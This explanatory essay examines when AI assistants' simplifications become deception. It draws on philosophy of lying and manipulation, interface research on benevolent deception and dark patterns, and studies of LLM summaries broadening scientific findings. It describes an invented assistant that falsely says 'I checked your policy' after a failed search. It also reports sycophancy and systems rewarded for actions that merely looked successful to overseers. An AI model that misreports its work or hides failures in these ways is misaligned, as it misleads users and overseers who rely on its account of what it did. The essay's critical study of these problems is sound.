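# When AI assistants' simplifications and interface framings become deception

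## What separates simplifying from deceiving

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each reply depends on a language model, written instructions from the company that runs the assistant (the provider), and software that searches documents, picks models and lays out the screen. Users see very little of this. Providers shorten explanations, trim expressions of doubt, give the assistant a friendly voice and play down failures, often to make the product easier to use. Some of these simplifications leave users with false beliefs about the subject of their question or how the assistant reached its answer. Philosophers, interface researchers and lawyers disagree about when that amounts to deception.

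In an invented example, a traveller cancels a trip because her father has fallen ill. The airline offers her a voucher, but she must accept it by Friday, and doing so would end any insurance claim. She uploads her travel-insurance policy to an assistant and asks whether it covers the cancellation. The document search fails, and the assistant switches to a weaker model, which answers from patterns it learned in training, without access to her policy. It drafts a reply saying that such policies "often" cover a parent's illness and that she should look at the exclusions. An editing step, following the provider's instructions to keep replies short and confident, cuts both qualifications and adds a cheerful "I checked your policy" at the start. She reads that she is covered and turns down the voucher.

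Every layer of this product could mislead her. The router, the software that decides which model answers a message, switched models without notifying her. The model guessed about policies in general, although she had asked about one document. The provider's instructions then led the model to leave out its doubt and falsely say it had checked. The interface displayed the result just as it would an answer drawn from her policy. This could happen without anyone at the company planning the combination. One engineer may have wanted fewer error messages, and a colleague may have wanted replies that people would finish reading. Even if the policy does cover her, she still wrongly believes that the product read it.

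### What an interface has to leave out

Not all of the missing detail harmed her. She did not need to know how the search divides a document into passages and ranks them, or how a model calculates its next word. A helpful abstraction leaves out detail without giving the user a false belief that matters to a decision. Every interface depends on such abstractions, because showing the whole process would make the answer hard to find.

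Whether an abstraction is helpful depends on what someone uses it for. A metro map straightens the lines and evens out the gaps between stations. This doesn't matter to a passenger working out where to change trains, but one deciding whether to walk between two stations may badly misjudge the distance. A false belief is usually called material if it is likely to change what the user decides or does. The failed search was material to the traveller because she would probably have opened the policy herself if she had known the search had failed.

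It also helps to distinguish ignorance from error. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon points out that not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing that it is Riga. An omission initially produces ignorance. It produces error when the user assumes there was nothing to report, and conversation encourages that assumption. According to *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026), users may fill the gaps in an interface with their own social expectations, and chatbots' ease of use may contribute to deception. A customer who hears a clerk say "I checked your policy" assumes that the clerk opened the file, and a user who reads those words on a screen may assume the same of an AI assistant.

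### Lies, omissions and true statements that mislead

Many philosophers find the dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, too broad. Under that definition, a white object that looks red in red light deceives whoever looks at it. The traditional definition that Mahon sets out therefore also requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally, and to know or believe that it is false. Deception also requires that someone be fooled, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

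Lying is only one way to deceive. On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. Someone who stays silent makes no statement and so does not lie, although a few writers also use the word for deliberate withholding. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan do recognise deception by omission, which includes letting a person acquire or keep a false belief. An employee deceives in this sense if they know that the board forced out the chief executive for mismanaging money but let a friend go on believing a news story that attributes the departure to ill health.

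Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

The insurance reply could have misled in any of these ways. "I checked your policy" has the outward form of a lie, and not mentioning the failed search is an omission. If the provider had replaced the false sentence with "Your policy is in your documents, and travel policies commonly cover a parent's illness," both halves could be true, but the traveller would probably still have concluded that the answer came from her policy. A reviewer who checked each sentence for accuracy would catch only the original wording.

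### Whether deception needs a deceiver

The reply has only the *form* of a lie because lying requires a speaker who disbelieves the statement, and it is controversial whether language models believe anything. The philosopher Thomas Carson eases this part of the problem by amending the traditional definition of deception to require only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. If Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, Carson counts this as deception. A system with no beliefs would meet that condition, but it would still fail the requirement of intention, which Carson keeps. Chisholm and Feehan allow that people can deceive unintentionally. Mahon lists several philosophers who agree with them, and many others who insist on intention and call unintentional cases "misleading".

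AI researchers have mostly tried to avoid the dispute by using functional definitions, which are based on the false belief a system produces and the role that belief plays in the system's behaviour. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), count a system as behaving deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, even if producing false beliefs is not its goal. They think there are good arguments that current systems may have beliefs and goals, on the functionalist view that having them means having a sufficiently complex set of capacities, but their definition does not depend on this.

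*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines deception even more broadly, as manipulation that induces false beliefs. It includes "banal" cases such as hallucination, in which a model produces fluent falsehoods with no strategic purpose. This is broader than the ordinary definition for people, as the review acknowledges. It seems too broad for judging interfaces, because it groups an isolated error about a date with a design that hides every failed search. Park and colleagues' definition distinguishes the two cases by including the word "systematically."

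*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for amending the European Union's AI law, would also make intention part of the definition of deception. An AI system would have to intentionally mislead people about its aims, its abilities, how it works or what effects it has. It would also have to aim at materially distorting the user's understanding, preferences or behaviour, in a way likely to cause significant harm. "I checked your policy" plainly misleads the traveller about how the system worked, and losing a voucher might count as significant harm, but the definition probably wouldn't cover the case because there was no intention to mislead. That may be reasonable for a rule that assigns blame. It is less useful to a designer who wants to know whether the product misleads people, since the traveller's mistake is the same whatever anyone intended.

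The functional definition leaves open how false beliefs could come to serve an outcome if nobody intended those beliefs. Preference training is one way this could happen. Developers collect judgements, from people or from another model, about which of several answers to a question is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers of the favoured kind. The judge may see the answer but not the work behind it, so an answer that sounds checked can be rated above one that admits to a failed search.

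Two papers give this worry some support. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* reports increasing discussion of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and connects it with maximising human preference. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* describes systems that were rewarded for actions that only looked successful to the human overseer. In such cases the overseer's false belief helps explain why the behaviour survived training, even if no one wanted it. However, preference training would explain only part of the insurance reply, because people wrote the instruction to sound confident and decided that a failed search should not show on the screen.

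### Three accounts of manipulation

Deception concerns what people believe, while manipulation broadly means influencing their choices in a way that bypasses or exploits their judgement rather than informing it. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues that the choice of definition has practical effects, because each one draws attention to some designs and away from others. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks through a user's purchases and outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." This message openly pressures the user and need not contain anything false.

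Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the person is not aware of how someone is influencing them and could not easily become aware of it. This definition fits the insurance reply, where the traveller had no practical way to discover the failed search or the change of model. It fits the health assistant less well. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. Klenk adds that the definition is incomplete unless it specifies what must stay hidden. If the hidden part is how the influence came about, any unlabelled text from an AI system that influences people would count as manipulation.

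Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also hold that someone must intend the hiding. On this view, software without intentions could not manipulate anyone, but a company could use it to manipulate people. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a similar reading of everyday complaints about manipulative algorithms, in which the real manipulators are the people who design the algorithms to have certain effects.

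Noggle's own account explains manipulation in terms of mistakes. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of those standards, so deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a belief. A 2025 version, the Mistake Account, also covers pressure. Noggle argues that when nagging works, the target gives in against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Noggle admits in an encyclopedia entry that it remains to be seen whether this explanation of pressure will convince other philosophers.

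The two versions apply differently to software. The 1996 definition refers to an attempt, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes it as requiring an agent who intentionally influences others away from standards that the agent endorses. That definition therefore excludes a system with no intentions and no standards of its own. The Mistake Account, in its short form, covers influence that works by inducing a mistake. That wording could fit the insurance reply, whose confident tone led the traveller to trust a guess, if the wording is not taken to imply an intention.

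Klenk argues instead that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but now calls it "indifference" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, the earlier name suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers. On this account, people can manipulate others without hiding anything or wanting anyone to be wrong. It therefore covers the health assistant if its makers chose shame because shame changes what people eat, and the insurance reply if the provider chose the confident tone because users like it.

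This makes Klenk's account the easiest of the three to apply to AI, and perhaps too easy. If a program cannot aim to show people their reasons, every influence it has on them seems indifferent, even a correct answer with the relevant policy clause beside it. Klenk accepts that the category is broad and denies that everything in it is wrong, but such a broad category doesn't help a designer decide what to change. The account is more useful when applied to the provider's choices, by asking whether the company would have kept a feature even if it did nothing to help users see their reasons. The company probably wouldn't have kept a policy quotation in that case, but it might well have kept a cheerful "I checked".

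Manipulation raises much the same dispute over intention as deception does. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could settle on features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had picked them. One could say that manipulation never requires intention, or that it always does and so the algorithm is not manipulative, but Noggle expects many readers to dislike both answers. Intermediate positions are that technology manipulates in a looser sense, for example, or that the algorithm is manipulative because its designers did not take enough care to prevent it. This last position fits assistants reasonably well, since it depends on what the provider could have foreseen and doesn't require deciding whether the model has a mind.

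### The question to ask of a simplification

Researchers can learn much about a design without settling any of this. Interface researchers already study benevolent deception, which aims to benefit the user as well as the developer, and dark patterns, which steer users against their own interests or intentions. They can observe how both affect users. For any simplification, they can ask which false beliefs it produces, whether those beliefs affect what people decide, and whether users would accept them if they understood the arrangement.

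The answers can differ within a single reply. The traveller might not mind a silent change of model when she wants dinner ideas, and might even prefer it to an error message. She would be unlikely to accept it, or the words "I checked your policy", when a voucher is about to expire.

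## What earlier interface research found about benevolent deception and dark patterns

Designers hid failures from users long before AI assistants existed. In the 1960s, the switching hardware in the first electronic telephone networks occasionally misdialled. Engineers could have disconnected the call or played an error message, but they let it go through to the wrong number because they thought this was less obtrusive. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. The computer scientist Eytan Adar heard this story as an undergraduate in the 1990s and has since collected hundreds of examples of deceptive design, according to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*.

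The callers' false belief did them little harm, because they would have hung up and redialled even if they had known that the exchange had failed. The strangers who answered the misdirected calls gained nothing, and the telephone company probably gained more than the callers did, since it kept its reputation for never making mistakes.

### Motive, means and opportunity

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013), Adar, Tan and Teevan argued that deception's bad name, though often deserved, had led researchers to focus on eliminating malicious designs and to ignore helpful ones. The University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017) credits Adar with coining the term "benevolent deception". Pacific Standard traces it to medicine, where some doctors soften a diagnosis or omit details because they believe bluntness would do more harm than good.

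The 2013 paper's framework of motive, means and opportunity comes from criminology. For a designer, the opportunity lies in the gap between how a system works and how its users think it works. Users form a mental model of any device, a rough idea of what it does and why, largely from what they can see and hear of it. In a telephone caller's mental model, the only obvious source of error was the caller's own dialing. The engineers knew about the other parts of the system, and they could correct the caller's idea, leave it alone or make use of it. In *Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception*, Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the 2013 paper's examples as manipulations of these mental models.

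Designers often deceive users to cover up a failure. When Netflix's servers were overloaded, for example, the service replaced its personal recommendations with a simpler list of popular films. Other deceptions make a system work better. Some speech-recognition software recognizes normal speech better than the halting voice people adopt for machines, so designers make the software sound more human than it is to encourage people to speak normally.

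Designers may also want to help the person they are deceiving. In VICE's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, Adar describes a robot for people recovering the use of an arm. A patient who moved the arm 10 degrees yesterday does so again today, but the robot displays 9. The patient tries harder and reaches 11. Shim and Arkin (2016), who studied deceptive robots with elderly people, call this kind of benevolent deception "other-oriented".

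*Stop masking your crappy apps* (Habib, 2017) describes three kinds of deception for software developers. A system image deception misrepresents what the system is doing, as when a "percent complete" bar fills up regardless of how much work remains. A behavioural deception makes something appear to change, for instance by blurring the screen to suggest motion. A mental model deception relies on habits that people learned from older devices. For example, some internet telephone apps play a ringing tone as soon as the user dials, which gives the app a few more seconds to place the call. Skype played artificial static during silences so that callers would not think the line had gone dead, according to *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars* (Waddell).

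Journalists writing about Adar's work have sometimes stretched the idea of benevolent deception to cover most of interface design. Pacific Standard calls the computer desktop, with its folders and bin, perhaps the most familiar deception of all. For most people the bin is a helpful abstraction, but like the metro map, it can mislead someone with a different purpose, such as selling a computer whose disk may still hold the deleted files.

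When Waddell asked where benevolent deception ends, Adar gave three rules. Designers should prefer an honest solution, the deception should measurably improve the product, and users should prefer the deceptive version if asked. In the VICE interview, Adar also stressed permission. A map app could get a habitually late person to leave earlier by exaggerating journey times. Adar thought this was probably acceptable if the person had decided to become punctual, but questionable if the company had decided it for them. Adar still considers honesty the best option in general, partly because a patient who discovers the robot's trick, for example, might stop trusting its readings.

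### What the experiments measured

Some of the earliest evidence on whether deception improves a product comes from research on progress bars. In *Faster Progress Bars* (2010), Chris Harrison, Zhiquan Yeo and Scott Hudson of Carnegie Mellon University asked people to compare animated progress bars with plain ones. The most effective design had stripes that moved against the direction of progress and gradually slowed. In a final experiment, it made the wait feel 11% shorter. The Oxford Internet Institute describes another technique from this research, in which the bar understates progress at the start and catches up towards the end, so the operation seems to speed up and users are more satisfied.

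Moving stripes on a progress bar change how long a wait feels, but the filled part of the bar can still be accurate. A bar that understates progress misinforms anyone deciding whether to wait or cancel. Hardly anyone makes that decision during a five-second download, though they might during a long one.

Other designers make the wait longer. Waddell noticed that TurboTax, an American tax-preparation program, showed a tax form lighting up line by line under a message saying it was looking over every detail. Waddell and a colleague read the website's source code and found that the animation lasted equally long for every user and did not appear to communicate with the company's servers once it had started. A spokesperson for Intuit, which makes TurboTax, said the company uses such features to offset the stress of doing taxes and to reassure customers that their returns are accurate.

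Adar once did something similar in an experimental bargaining game. The software encrypted and compared two players' bids almost instantly, and the speed confused them. Adar added an animation that filled the screen with asterisks. Players then seemed more delighted, although nobody tested this formally.

In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School report five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. On the travel site, people waited up to a minute for flight results. Some watched a changing list of the airlines being searched, while others saw only a progress bar. People valued the service more when they could see the search, and could even prefer a site that made them wait to one that gave identical results at once. Buell and Norton attributed this partly to reciprocity, because people who saw effort on their behalf felt inclined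 to give something back. But when the dating site produced poor matches, visible effort made people rate it lower.

Buell and Norton call this kind of display "operational transparency", and a company can provide it honestly by showing a search as it happens. But users would see the same screen if the search had finished before the animation began, and they would presumably value the service just as much. A company that measures only satisfaction therefore has little reason to prefer the honest display. The same problem affects displays of effort in AI assistants.

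Controls can please people without doing anything. Many pedestrian-crossing buttons and "close door" buttons in lifts merely give impatient people a sense of control. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave Twitter users a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts in their feed would be. The slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale even when it shuffled the feed at random. When posts contradicted the setting, participants easily found reasons why they still fitted it.

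In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), a team including Hsu, Koshy and Vaccaro investigated why. People might see an improvement because they expect the slider to produce one. They might also enjoy clicking, like having a control whether or not they use it, or find a shuffled feed more interesting than a chronological one. To separate these explanations, the team randomly assigned American adults to five versions of a Twitter feed and analysed the responses of 762 of them. Each person browsed for 60 seconds. One version had a working slider, one had a placebo slider that showed random portions of the feed, and one had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The other two had no control and showed the posts in either chronological or random order.

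The effect almost disappeared. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups, about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, was between the working slider and the random feed without a control. Follow-up experiments with 123 people who used Twitter at least monthly copied more of the 2018 design and also found only a small effect.

The average effect was weak partly because fewer than a third of the people who had a slider in the main experiment used it. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction rose slightly as a result. The results fitted the explanation based on expectations and gave little support to the other three.

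People who used the working slider felt no more in control than those who used the fake one. Apparently, they couldn't easily tell after a minute of browsing whether the control worked. Placebo controls are therefore easy to use without detection, but a gain of 0.13 points is too small to justify misleading people about what they are reading. Hsu and colleagues conclude that placebo controls on social media are rarely ethical, partly because many people get their news there and may need to know how popular a source really is.

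For *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users the posts that Facebook's algorithm had selected for them alongside everything their friends had posted. Of these users, 25 had not known that Facebook selected posts at all. Their first reactions were surprise and anger, and they were most upset when posts from close friends and family were missing. Participants had often assumed that a friend had chosen to exclude them.

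Like the telephone callers, these users blamed a person for something a machine had done, but their mistake could do more harm. A caller loses a few seconds redialling, whereas someone who thinks a friend has withdrawn may withdraw too. Yet by the end of the study, most participants were satisfied with the content of their feeds. Two to six months later, most reported about the same satisfaction as before they learned of the algorithm. They also used the site more actively and felt more in control of it. Forty people are too few to show how users in general would react, but the results weaken the argument that people are happier not knowing.

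### Dark patterns

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for a website that catalogued tricks in apps and on the web. The site now calls them deceptive patterns. A design pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem, such as a dropdown list for choosing a country. Dark patterns are reusable tricks, and typical examples are a false warning that stock is low and an "unsubscribe" link that looks like ordinary text.

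*Deceptive Contexts* distinguishes dark patterns from "antipatterns", which cause more problems than they solve and may result from inexperience. Brignull's 2013 definition of a dark pattern describes an interface "carefully crafted to trick users", which implies intention. But not every dark pattern involves deception. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a site that openly obstructs visitors by requiring them to subscribe to a newsletter before they can enter.

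Researchers later studied dark patterns in particular settings, including video games and privacy controls. In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues proposed five general strategies: nagging, obstruction (making a task harder than it needs to be), sneaking (hiding or delaying relevant information), interface interference (making some options more prominent than others) and forced action. By 2024 there were so many competing lists that Gray and other researchers merged ten of them into one scheme with 64 types.

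Newer work covers more than buttons and menus. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek's *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2024) describes interfaces that play on people's emotions, pester them, mother them or become passive-aggressive. For *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026), Baroni, Puska and Pereira reviewed the computer science literature and built an interactive catalogue to make users and designers more aware of deceptive patterns. Other researchers have begun to build benchmarks that test chatbots for dark patterns.

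*Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) measured how common dark patterns are on shopping websites, which a taxonomy cannot do. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 11,000 of these sites as a shopper would, adding products to the basket and continuing to the checkout. It collected text from about 53,000 product pages, and the researchers then grouped and inspected that text. They found 1,818 dark patterns, on about 11% of the sites. The true number is probably higher, since this method could not detect tricks that depend on colour or layout.

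Mathur and colleagues also checked whether some of the messages were true, and found deceptive ones on 183 sites. On 140 of them, a countdown timer was misleading because it restarted or the offer remained available after the time ran out. Some sites used random numbers to generate messages about what other customers were doing. The team also identified 22 outside companies that supplied dark patterns, so shops didn't have to design their own.

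The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how such designs change people's choices. In the first experiment of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), they offered nearly 2,000 Americans a data-protection plan that participants believed was real, and randomly varied how hard it was to refuse. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% signed up. A mild version marked acceptance as "recommended" and asked people who declined to give a reason, and 25.8% signed up. An aggressive version added further screens that people had to sit through before they could refuse, and 41.9% signed up.

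Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, so a company using the mild version could have more than doubled its sign-ups without hearing many complaints. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than better educated ones. Once the design included dark patterns, raising the plan's price made almost no difference to sign-ups, which suggests that many of the extra customers had not weighed the plan's cost against its value.

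In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were especially effective. Messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sign-ups, even though Mathur and colleagues had found countdown timers on hundreds of shopping sites. Either urgency works better for discounts than for data protection, or shops gain little from it. The result for hidden information matters more for AI assistants, because an answer can leave out an important condition without visibly pressuring the user.

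### When the same trick helps or harms

The fake countdown timer and the TurboTax animation both run for a preset time and measure nothing, but they create different beliefs. The shopper believes that the offer is about to end, which affects whether to buy now or look elsewhere. The TurboTax customer believes that the program is checking the tax return at that moment. Waddell wondered whether it had been checking all along. If it had, the customer is wrong only about the timing and would probably do nothing differently on learning the truth. But if the program had skipped a check, the customer might file a faulty return. The animation would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the screen whether a check had been skipped.

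A single false belief can also affect several decisions. A viewer who mistakes Netflix's list of popular films for personal recommendations risks little more than watching a film they don't enjoy. But TurboTax bills customers at the end, and Waddell suggests they may be more willing to pay 50 or 100 dollars after seeing the program appear to do a lot of work. Their belief about how much work it did could influence a purchase even if it made no difference to the accuracy of their tax returns.

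Benevolent deception is supposed to benefit the developer as well as the user, so asking who gains is a poor way to tell it from a dark pattern. Adar told Waddell that a good deception usually benefits everyone involved, because happy users come back. Intuit, for example, gains from calmer customers. Waddell adds that it also gains when taxes seem difficult, and that the company has lobbied against simplifying the American tax code. A more useful test is whether the user is better off than with an honest version of the product. The patient using the arm robot may recover faster than with accurate readings, but the shopper would be better off without the fake timer.

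Users' reactions on learning the truth are further evidence, but they can be hard to interpret. On the night of the 2016 American presidential election, the *New York Times* website displayed its forecasts on dials with trembling needles. Readers who looked at the source code found that the movement was random, and many were furious. Gregor Aisch, one of the designers, replied that the needles moved only within the forecast's margin of error, so the trembling represented real uncertainty. He also suspected that some of the anger was about the election result. Even if every position of the needle was defensible, the display may still have misled people who took each twitch for new information.

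Asking people about designs in general doesn't settle which ones they would accept. Google's *Unpacking deceptive designs* reports a survey in six European countries, in which most people did not know the term "dark patterns" but had strong intuitions about how much different practices affect users. Their views also depended heavily on context. Google has an interest in how regulators define dark patterns, but the finding about context is plausible. People could easily accept a fake progress bar in a game and object to one in a tax program.

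Disclosing possible deception can also reduce trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied the external displays that automated vehicles use to signal to other road users. The researchers told one group that the display might deceive them and told another nothing. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each trial. The warned group trusted the display significantly less, whether or not it had deceived them. If people come to expect benevolent deception, honest products may therefore lose trust too, a harm designers would miss if they considered only the benefits to their own users.

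### Who decides that a deception is benevolent

This assumes that whoever judges the design does so fairly, and the judge is usually the designer. Waddell notes that most designers never get the chance to ask users whether they want to be tricked, so the designers decide for them. Designers also work for companies that often profit from the trick.

The industrial designer Dieter Rams held that good design is honest. The University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?* explains that he saw dishonesty as a shortcut that gets people to accept a product without the painstaking work good design requires. Intuit, for instance, could have tried to reassure its customers by listing the checks it had actually run.

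Defenders of benevolent deception can point to cases where the designer's motives are hard to doubt, such as a bus stop outside a care home in Düsseldorf that no bus serves. Residents with dementia who wander off trying to get home sit there and wait until someone gently invites them back inside. UX Magazine's *How Deceptive Is Your Persuasive Design* argues that deceiving people is acceptable if it is in their best interests or if they have implicitly consented, as the audience at a magic show does. For Alzheimer's patients, it relies on the consent of relatives and suggests that the patients would probably have agreed earlier in their lives. But a magic show's audience comes to be fooled, which isn't true of people using a tax program.

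A better reply is that people other than the designer can judge whether a deception meets Adar's rules. They can measure whether patients recover faster and ask users whether they would accept the deception. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of participants found a placebo treatment acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. Most people, then, do not object to benevolent deception in itself. But if opinions about software are similar, a designer who deceives all users deceives roughly a fifth who would have refused.

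User satisfaction is poor evidence that a deception helps, because the false belief may be what makes people satisfied. A TurboTax customer can feel reassured whether or not the return is correct. Counting the errors in filed returns would be more convincing, as would measuring how far patients can move their arms once the robot's readings are accurate again.

Asking for permission first would meet much of the objection, and it need not ruin the effect. Hsu and colleagues note that "open-label" placebos can work even when patients know what they are taking, and Adar thinks some people might knowingly accept a map app that exaggerates journey times. Hsu and colleagues also think a placebo control could be justified in rare cases, such as when a platform ignores requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder. The justification is that the person would endorse this to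 protect their own health. Permission might help here too, since the platform could offer this as a setting for the person to turn on while they are well.

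## Simplified explanations that lose their qualifications

A medical trial tests a treatment on certain people, at a certain dose, for a certain time. Researchers usually report these limits along with the result, which makes the report harder to read. An assistant asked for a short or plain version can delete the limits, leaving a general sentence in the present tense, such as "the drug improves blood sugar". The reader may believe that the drug works for more people, or for longer, than the trial showed. As with paltering, the sentence can mislead even if it is true.

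### One trial result, shortened

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, discuss a trial of dulaglutide, an injected diabetes drug. The researchers who ran the trial concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin. The drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes.

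| Trial's conclusion | Model's sentence | What a reader may come to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week | No dose | The result holds at any dose |
| Better than a placebo | "Effective" | It works as well as other diabetes drugs |
| Through 26 weeks | No time limit | It keeps working for years |
| "Was superior" | "Is" effective | This is an established fact, not one trial's result |
| No effect on BMI | No mention of BMI | It may also reduce weight |
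| No mention of safety | "Safe" | The researchers concluded that it is safe |

The model also dropped the reference to metformin and insulin, but the trial covered patients with and without them, so few readers would be misled. Adding the word "safe" is a different kind of change from dropping a detail. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which compares clinical claims with quotations from their sources, labels the two separately. A claim is an "unsupported addition" if the quotation doesn't address the point, and "scope inflation" if the claim widens the population stated in the quotation.

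Additions are easier to catch than omissions. A reader can check the trial's conclusion and see that it doesn't say "safe", but nothing in the summary would prompt them to look for the missing 26 weeks.

Suppose the user asks for something even shorter and gets "Dulaglutide treats type 2 diabetes". The claim now covers everyone with the disease instead of only young people. It is true, since doctors also prescribe the drug to adults, but this trial is no evidence for it.

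### How often models broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and on 100 full-length articles about clinical studies. They collected 4,900 summaries, including 4,300 of abstracts. Two coders marked each text's conclusions as "restricted" or "generalized". A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them.

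A conclusion counted as generalized if it was a generic, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A generic is a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective". A model counted as overgeneralizing when its summary contained a generalized conclusion and the original text did not. The coders did not judge whether the broader claim was true.

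Across all the abstracts, the odds of containing a generalized conclusion were about twice as high for the models' summaries as for the originals. The models differed greatly. The next table gives the percentage of summaries in which each of the six newer models overgeneralized when given 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
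| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Twenty of these abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion, so the highest possible score was 80%. LLaMA 3.3 came close to broadening every finding it could. The opposite error, making a broad conclusion narrower, occurred in at most 7% of summaries.

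Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the overall odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation and tried only one wording. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but many chat apps don't let users change this setting.

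For the full-length articles, the researchers compared summaries by three of the models with summaries that experts wrote for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds that a model's summary contained one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert summary. That is a large difference, but it does not mean that the models' summaries contained them five times as often. If 30% of the expert summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models' summaries at about 68%.

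People overstate findings too, including this study's. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% figure is for one model given one prompt, and the study measured whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were wrong.

### Whether newer models do better

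Peters and Chin-Yee chose their four older models in January 2024 and tested the six newer ones in March 2025, so all ten are now out of date. They reported that newer models tended to do worse, but the trend was uneven. With the simple request, 51 of LLaMA 2's 100 medical summaries contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Among OpenAI's models, the count rose from 50 for GPT-4 Turbo to 65 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5.

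No one seems to have fully repeated the experiment on 2026 models. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the blogger Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. However, that test used a single article, and larger studies of related tasks are less reassuring.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined long research reports that AI systems wrote from many sources. A judging model scored how far each conclusion went beyond the documents the report cited. Depending on the set of questions, it found material overstatements in 23% to 32% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, about 45% to 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be somewhat high, since a human annotator agreed with the judge only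 62% of the time when it found a material overstatement. Still, Claude's good record in 2025 evidently does not extend to every kind of summary.

One cause was that the systems had barely read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search results, so it may never have seen the qualifications it left out. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%, a much larger drop than either change produced alone.

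Models can also leave out limits they are able to identify. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked leading models whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. In 43 cases drawn from newly accepted papers, a model described an earlier paper as answering all or nearly all of the question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. A provider could therefore catch many overstatements by having the model compare its draft with the source before the user sees it.

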